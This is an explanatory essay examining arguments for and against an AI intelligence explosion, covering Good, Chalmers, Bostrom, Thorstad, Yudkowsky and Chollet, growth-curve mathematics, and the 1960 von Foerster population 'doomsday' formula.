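# The intelligence explosion: objections to its timing and mechanism, and which weaker claims remain

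## What the intelligence-explosion claim says

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, that those systems will build better ones still, and that progress will speed up until machines far surpass people at intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction, internet forums and a few academic papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper written partly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, now asks governments to prepare for one.

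*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) usefully distinguishes three terms that people use as near-synonyms: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn contribute more. The term covers an AI that helps people build a separate successor as well as one that rewrites itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) thought the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on a different term.

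An intelligence explosion is a sustained period in which AI doing AI research makes AI capability grow at an accelerating rate. The research needs compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. Better chips can help speed up this process, but they take years to design and manufacture. Better software can be used in the research almost at once, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

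### Good's argument and Vinge's addition

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965, needed two sentences for the argument. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
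3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the reasoning for it in *The Singularity* (2010): if people designed the machine, and the machine designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself.

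Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, since they follow almost from the definition. The weak point is the inference from step 4 to step 5. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine adds the same 10 points and takes a year to do it. Then ability grows steadily, without an explosion. To conclude that there will be an explosion, Good needs a further premise about how large the gains are, how much effort each gain takes and how long each round of design lasts, which he does not give. Cunningham and colleagues quote his "unquestionably" and answer that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the process.

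In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of runaway self-improvement. He also argued that people cannot predict what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives, a point where "our models must be discarded". Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that a superhuman intelligence would be faster than humans in a similar way. By his account, science-fiction writers had already noticed "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

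Vinge's claim is in one respect broader than Good's. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology, none of which requires AI systems to do AI research. His claim also differs in kind, because it concerns the failure of prediction rather than the rate of growth. Later writers blurred this difference, and Chalmers counts three senses of "singularity" in use: a loose one (ever faster technological change with unpredictable results), a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate one, which he prefers, meaning Good's recursive process with or without the infinity. It is clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for the growth and "Singularity" for the break in human history that its proponents expect the growth to cause.

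### A quantity, its growth and a break

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad borrows a three-part template from Ammon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and growth must continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Chalmers similarly requires a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

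Some parts of the claim could be true without the others. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, take seriously the possibility that AI systems rapidly get better at the narrow task of making AI software more efficient while their broader, economically useful abilities lag. Growth in one quantity would then accelerate, perhaps without a break in history.

The quantity is the least settled of the three parts. Researchers have no agreed scale for general intelligence, so they track substitutes, two of which are common.

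METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of computer tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, often 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. This lets analysts compare an old model with a new one even when no single benchmark suits both.

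Neither number is the same thing as intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially. A model that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

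### Shapes of growth

Growth can accelerate in absolute terms or in percentage terms. Savings at a fixed 5% interest grow by more money every year, so they accelerate in absolute terms, but their growth rate stays at 5%. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Cunningham and colleagues use the stricter percentage sense, which requires the growth rate itself to rise. This is the sense that matters for whether the feedback runs away.

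The table shows four made-up quantities. All of them start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential, no end date | Faster than exponential, infinite at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | infinite |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 512 | no value |

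The linear quantity adds half a unit a year, and the exponential one doubles every two years. In the next column, which follows the formula 2 to the power t²/4 with t in years, the growth rate rises steadily without limit. The doublings in the last column take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, each half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 4. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

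The last column matches a thought experiment that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because human-level designers work on it, and AI systems running on those computers then take over as the designers. Each doubling of speed then halves the wait for the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since the designers could get faster without getting smarter.

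At year 3.5 the last two columns are nearly equal, although one quantity becomes infinite six months later and the other never does. Real data would be noisier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

By Thorstad's figures, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

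How long such growth lasts matters as much as its shape. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Four claims, strongest first

Someone who affirms or denies an intelligence explosion may have any of four claims in mind:

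1. Capability heads for infinity at a finite date.
2. AI progress keeps speeding up through its own feedback, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute, until it meets some ceiling. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
3. AI research done by AI produces a large but temporary burst, such as several years of progress in one.
4. AI speeds up AI research, with no runaway.

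Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the claim that a quantity becomes infinite by a finite date, which is a stricter usage than most. Few people, if any, believe this claim literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Chalmers grants that physics forbids it. People who use such equations usually mean that the curve fits well for a while, after which factors outside the equation dominate. An objection that only rules out infinity therefore does little to weaken their view. For example, if each turn of the loop must take some minimum time, infinity can't be reached by a finite date, but acceleration could still be self-sustaining.

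Self-sustaining acceleration is probably closest to what Good had in mind, and its consequences depend heavily on how high the ceiling is. The ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, or a much lower one set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. If it is only slightly above the best human researchers, the acceleration ends early and may not produce anything worth calling a Singularity. If it is many orders of magnitude higher, people living through the acceleration would hardly care that it had a limit.

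It is unclear whether a temporary burst counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition does not specify how long the acceleration must last, so a temporary burst could satisfy it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes an even simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times faster but progress otherwise follows the same curve as before, so the growth rate jumps once and then stops rising. Society would still face a decade's worth of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

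Hardly anyone disputes the weakest claim, that AI speeds up AI research. AI systems have already found a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in AI training, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But such feedback is common. Better computer chips run the software that engineers use to design the next generation of chips, and this has not caused runaway progress in the chip industry. Evidence that AI helps AI researchers therefore supports the weakest claim directly, but it supports the stronger claims only to the extent that it indicates how strong the feedback is.

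### Objections to timing and objections to mechanism

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. That counts against his timing but not against the five steps, which concern what happens after the machine exists. Objections to timing concern when AI systems will be able to do the research, while objections to mechanism concern whether the loop accelerates once they can. Objections to mechanism would therefore apply even if such a system appeared tomorrow.

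Chalmers builds the distinction into his version of the argument. He argues that there will be human-level AI "before long", AI above human level "soon after" that, and superintelligence "soon after" that. He is deliberately cautious about the timescales, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Disputing "before long" changes only when the process starts, but disputing the final "soon after" may also challenge the mechanism, since a loop that takes decades to make much progress has weak feedback or very slow cycles. Chalmers also adds the condition "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a government ban that stopped AI research would not refute him.

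Thorstad sorts earlier critics along similar lines. Some doubted that "general intelligence" is a coherent concept, and some denied that machines would reach human level soon. For the sake of argument, he accepts that the concept is coherent and that machines will reach human level soon, but he disputes the growth assumptions.

### Dropping and reframing

Some critics want to stop organising forecasts and policy around the idea of an intelligence explosion, either because they think it is false or because they think it is unhelpful even if true. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion makes the second argument. It argues that AI is on course to become superhuman in most domains at its current steady pace, and that slowing progress would only postpone an explosion by a few years if one is possible, so the debate about whether it will happen may not matter much.

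Reframing the idea means keeping the worry about AI improving AI but attaching it to a weaker or more measurable claim. Cunningham and colleagues do this when they set aside disputes over recursive self-improvement and ask whether growth would keep accelerating if outside inputs were held fixed. Someone who claims only a plain speed-up has abandoned the idea rather than reframed it, because that claim does not include an explosion.

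## The philosophical argument for an explosion and the case against it

In 2010 Chalmers supplied the premise about the size of each gain that Good's argument lacked, and his version stands or falls with it.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is superintelligence. Without the time limits and the "absent defeaters" clauses, the argument is short:

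1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he relied less on the evolutionary argument. Intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so its evolution on Earth may be weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

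Chalmers bases the second premise on ordinary experience with software, where people can usually improve a program or learning algorithm soon after they get it working. He expects the same of most methods that could produce AI, but admits exceptions. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to adjust it to produce geniuses, and simulating a brain more exactly would not make the simulation more intelligent. He thinks even a method like these would help researchers find one they could extend.

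The explosion comes from the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can design is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best machine it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best people can design, which is the first machine itself. At 10% per round, the second machine is 21% more intelligent than people, the third is 33% more intelligent, and the nth has 1.1 to the power n times the human level of intelligence. Reaching 100 times the human level takes 49 rounds. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

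This growth is exponential in the number of rounds. If every round takes equally long, intelligence grows by a fixed percentage a year, which is not acceleration in the strict sense. Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, but faster hardware only makes the rounds short. It doesn't make each one shorter than the last. So someone could accept all his premises and expect superintelligence to arrive through steady exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration requires rounds that keep getting shorter or percentage gains that keep getting larger.

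The thesis may also be false, in which case the gains could shrink towards a limit. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle built into the process itself. He gives less weight to the possibilities that human minds are already near the upper limit of intelligence or that people are not quite clever enough to design anything cleverer. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop right at the limit. In his view, the most likely obstacle overall is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

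Chalmers has a version of the argument that does not use the word "intelligence", so doubts about whether the word names a single thing do not defeat the argument. This version requires an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode with little change in wisdom.

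### One observation in support

Chalmers's positive evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to lead to a large difference in what they design, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. First, it covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or run into shortages. Sceptics can grant that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over a long process of self-improvement. Second, he argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example does not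 show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability.

Chalmers can avoid the second objection by talking about design ability throughout, as the version of his argument that leaves out intelligence allows. Thorstad replies that the example then fails, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything and because Turing's record suggests that he was much better at design than an average person.

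Both objections succeed against the example. They remove the thesis's main support but do not show that it is false. Chalmers had already conceded much of this. In the 2012 symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions stipulate a minimum gain at every step, but he accepted that one could then question whether machines would keep achieving that minimum. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

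Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. Teachers can train other teachers, so a good enough teacher could train even better ones, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. He suspects the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the human brain's capacity limits what any teacher can achieve. Defenders of the original argument have to explain why AI design doesn't face similar problems.

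The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that people made every discovery in history with brains of essentially the same design. They could use the gains from agriculture or science to build better tools, but not larger or faster brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind.

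Yudkowsky compares the question to one about nuclear reactors. Engineers describe a reactor by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first man-made self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all of them had come out immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to separate three views of what happens when AI reinvests its work in AI: the gains die out, they compound at roughly the pace of an economy, or, as he believes, they compound fast because the AI can rewrite its own software at once instead of waiting for new chip factories.

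### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 argument is closer to a growth model. As Thorstad sets it out, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose AI systems do the designing and their effort is proportional to their intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the speed of improvement is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed is proportional to I squared, and intelligence follows the same course to infinity as in Solomonoff's thought experiment. In this model, acceleration in the strict sense requires recalcitrance to fall.

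Bostrom gives five reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low:

- After the first working simulation of a brain, engineers could quickly simplify it or make simulations of other people's brains.
- A system could absorb much more knowledge, for instance the whole Library of Congress.
- Engineers could run the system on more or faster hardware.
- A single clever software insight might be all that is missing.
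- Once a system is good enough at general reasoning, it could turn that reasoning on its own improvement.

Thorstad finds the first three plausible but overinterpreted. Simulated brains, training data and hardware would probably all improve, but nothing in these scenarios shows that the improvements would be large enough or last long enough to cause an explosion. The training data, for example, would include material that humanity already has, such as the Library of Congress. He thinks the last two reasons restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence. That seems a little harsh on the fifth, which describes a definite mechanism, though Bostrom still needs to show how strong it is.

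The case for recalcitrance falling as 1/I draws on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers roughly in line with the record for hardware and software together. If constant effort produces exponential growth, each further unit of capacity takes less effort than the last, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

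Thorstad accuses him of misreading the record in two ways. Transistor counts doubled, but the intelligence of computers did not rise at the same rate. Research effort also did not stay constant, since the semiconductor industry had to increase it about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the doublings going.

The first charge is the more damaging. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies transistor counts about three-million-fold, while effort rose only eighteenfold, so each added transistor took far less effort. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell steeply. Yudkowsky similarly observes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. If intelligence instead rises by an equal step each time transistor counts double, each step takes more effort than the last, and recalcitrance has risen. So the hardware record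 supports Bostrom's formula only if intelligence keeps pace with hardware. Otherwise he has lost his evidence for falling recalcitrance, though recalcitrance might still fall for some other reason.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt the growth that the singularity hypothesis requires. The first is the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and argues that such a claim needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. Growth that stays exponential or faster through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary by this definition, so showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

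The difficulty is deciding how low the prior should be. Yudkowsky collects historical growth records and finds almost every kind of growth curve. World output has grown exponentially, while in many scientific fields exponentially growing investment may have produced a constant amount of progress each year. He complains that each forecaster picks a different precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson starts from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster mode of growth. He expects another such transition and infers that the economy could then have a doubling time of between a week and a month. Another writer groups the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far.

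Yudkowsky proposes modelling the causes of growth instead of choosing a favourite precedent. He admits that such models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own makes only vague qualitative predictions. He therefore weakens the case for a very low prior without supplying the strong evidence that Thorstad asks for.

Thorstad's demand shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the intelligence explosion hypothesis. It is a strong objection to the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, but a much weaker one to the claim that there will be a burst lasting a few years. Thorstad separates the hypothesis he attacks from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration.

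### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing a pond without restocking it leaves the fish that are hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

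Thorstad grants that AI researchers would find it easier than people do to keep up with a growing body of knowledge. But he argues that they would still run out of easy discoveries, because that depends on the problem rather than on who works on it. A small decline in productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky had answered an objection of this kind in 2013. He says Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers solved increasingly difficult problems while their brains ran at a constant speed. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, every faster chip would give them more thinking time per year, and the past rate of progress would no longer be a guide to the future rate. He imagines minds a million times faster than human ones, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange, he argues, to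 expect them to take the usual eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips. He also thinks it would be an odd coincidence if chip design became much harder just when AI systems took it over.

So whether progress accelerates depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research work as the last, but also doubles the work that AI systems do in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows.

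Thorstad is right that research productivity declines, and he notes that many defenders include the decline in their own models. The decline would refute self-sustaining acceleration only if it were steep enough. This is his most important objection because it is the one that measurements could settle.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the remaining tenth cannot, so the whole can become at most ten times faster. AI research might have many such bottlenecks. Researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and these may be close to their best possible performance. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody could make them all thousands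 of times more efficient overnight.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles. Uranium in a reactor does not push out a neutron-absorbing rod, but a company that runs short of one input buys another or redesigns its process. An AI short of chips might improve its software or rent hardware. The reply is reasonable for inputs that have substitutes, but not where progress has to wait for an experiment that takes a certain time to run. Yudkowsky limits his millionfold speed-up to thinking that does not have to wait on the outside world.

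Thorstad first concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. In his summary he makes the much stronger claim that one would be enough to halt an explosion, which the example does not support. A process that becomes ten times faster and then stops speeding up has not halted. A fixed bottleneck of this sort limits how fast the process can become but still allows a temporary burst, which could be large if the bottleneck is narrow.

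Physical limits are the most familiar objection. Moore's law is running into several: densely packed transistors overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually. Even when engineers find a way around a limit, growth is likely to slow while they look.

Chalmers accepts limits of this kind but sees little reason to think that human brains are near them. Yudkowsky compares the brain with what physics allows. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he estimates that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as the physical minimum at room temperature. An explosion that depends on better hardware would still require engineers to build machines that exploit this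 margin, so Thorstad's examples from chip manufacturing remain relevant to it. They matter less for an explosion driven by software on existing chips.

Physical limits refute only the strongest claim, that capability becomes infinite, and set a ceiling for the others. Even if the algorithmic limit of intelligence is close to the human level, a machine near that limit might be so fast that its arrival would still be something close to a singularity. Chalmers imagines a machine no cleverer than the best humans that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

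### Intelligence and its inputs

Thorstad's last general objection concerns how much intelligence grows as computing power increases. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad says that anyone who believes this should explain what "intelligence" means in the claim and why the ability to design AI would increase to match.

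If he is right, steady exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power, and an explosion would need far faster growth still.

One weakness of the objection is that it depends on how progress is measured. The same progress in chess looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the explosion argument to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and says that none has done so. The time horizons that METR measures are an obvious candidate, although the ability to finish long tasks is not the same as the ability to design better AI.

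The other reply is that computing power is not the only input. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher on roughly a fifth of the computing power. The whole improvement therefore came from software. He adds that the human cortex has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet humans seem to get much more than four times the practical benefit, and he credits most of the difference to better mental "software".

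Thorstad can answer that software ideas also get harder to find, but then the dispute is again about whether research effort can grow faster than difficulty. On its own, the objection counts strongly against an explosion driven by hardware, and against any claim that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent as a matter of course. It does not rule out acceleration in a narrower quantity, such as the efficiency of AI training.

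### Chollet's objection from environment and culture

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep-learning tool Keras, rejected the concept of general intelligence as well as the growth that Thorstad doubts. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it passage by passage. It argues that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an explosion, without trying to prove that one will happen.

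Chollet begins from the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human. In his example, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days.

The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to every possible world, including those with no pattern to learn. MIRI illustrates the difference with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is about two-thirds. After a few hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed guess on the first coin, and it adapts to any other coin. A person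 can also spot a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, that Laplace's rule would miss. None of these methods beats chance on a fair coin, yet each is more general than the one before in a world that contains patterns. This answers Chollet's use of the theorem. Chalmers's argument can also be made with programming ability alone, so the explosion does not depend on "general" intelligence.

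Chollet's stronger point is that minds depend on bodies, surroundings and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, which suggests to him that the environment, not the brain, holds people back. He adds that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than any single person to design something greater than itself.

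Contributors to the 2012 symposium had also raised embodiment and culture, and Chalmers replied that designers can supply both by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. MIRI accepts that an AI needs some experience of its environment but denies that it must need a lot or acquire it slowly. Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had worked out over generations. So the general principle that no single system can outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge is false.

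Go is a favourable case, though, because the program could play as many games as it needed inside the computer, and the rules determined who had won. Much research has neither advantage, since an experiment may be expensive and its results open to dispute. MIRI sees no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, but one favourable example cannot establish that.

Chollet's argument from high-IQ people is weaker. All human brains are similar in size and design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. MIRI points out that nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never walk on the Moon. Chollet also asserts that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. MIRI guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, might make progress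 fifty times faster. That figure isn't based on data, but for Chollet to be right, such researchers would have to make progress hardly any faster than researchers do now.

Dependence on the environment may therefore slow each round of improvement, especially where learning requires contact with the physical world. Like the other bottlenecks, this limits how fast the process can go but does not rule out acceleration.

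The essay's most serious argument concerns science, which Chollet considers perhaps the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make further discoveries, yet in his view progress is roughly linear. He argues that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He infers that self-improving systems in general progress linearly or level off, because bottlenecks and counter-reactions offset the gains.

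MIRI broadly agrees about the slowdown in recent science, but blames human institutions and the fact that every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a program can copy what another program knows. Chollet's case connects to Thorstad's here, because Thorstad attributes the slowdown to the problems themselves. AI researchers may avoid the slowdown if human limitations are the main cause, but if the cause is the problems, they will face it too, and their numbers and speed will have to grow fast enough to overcome it. The history of science cannot show which explanation is right, because humans did all of the research.

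MIRI disputes the wider claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially through the same kind of feedback. This one case refutes the claim, but it shows only that feedback can compound, not whether growth can accelerate in the strict sense.

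## Dates drawn from long-run trends

For most of recorded history, the percentage growth rate of the human population rose as the population grew. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that if this trend continued, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Most early dates for the Singularity come from fitting a curve to a quantity with a long record and extending it to the year in which it reaches some threshold or goes to infinity. The date will be wrong if the quantity stops following the curve, or if it keeps following the curve but crossing the threshold doesn't have the effect the forecaster expected.

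### The population curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the ordinary equation for exponential growth. Biologists often make the percentage growth rate shrink as the population becomes crowded. The result is an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different, because people communicate and can work together against nature instead of only competing with one another. They therefore made the percentage rise with the number of people. This gave them the formula

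N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the year. They chose the three numbers to fit 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the formula typically missed those estimates by about 7%. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the wait until late 2026 halves. The yearly increase is roughly proportional to the square of the population, just as the growth of intelligence is in Bostrom's model when recalcitrance falls.

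The table compares the formula with the actual population, rounded.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula did well for three decades after publication. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for that year, very close to the real figure. The gap then grew quickly, and the formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026.

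In von Foerster and colleagues' formula, population grows less than thirtyfold over the 1,958 years of their record, then without limit in the remaining 69. They had thought the extrapolation modest because it went only 4% beyond their last observation in calendar time. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures show how steadily population had followed the curve, but they don't guarantee that it would continue to.

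Population growth slowed because parents had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, explains that the earlier growth came from medicine, hygiene and better food production keeping more children alive, not from parents choosing to have more. Once more children survived, families became smaller, and contraception and the move to cities also reduced family size. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed almost exactly this remedy, a halving of the birth rate to a little over two children per family, but they expected it to require a deliberate system of control that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

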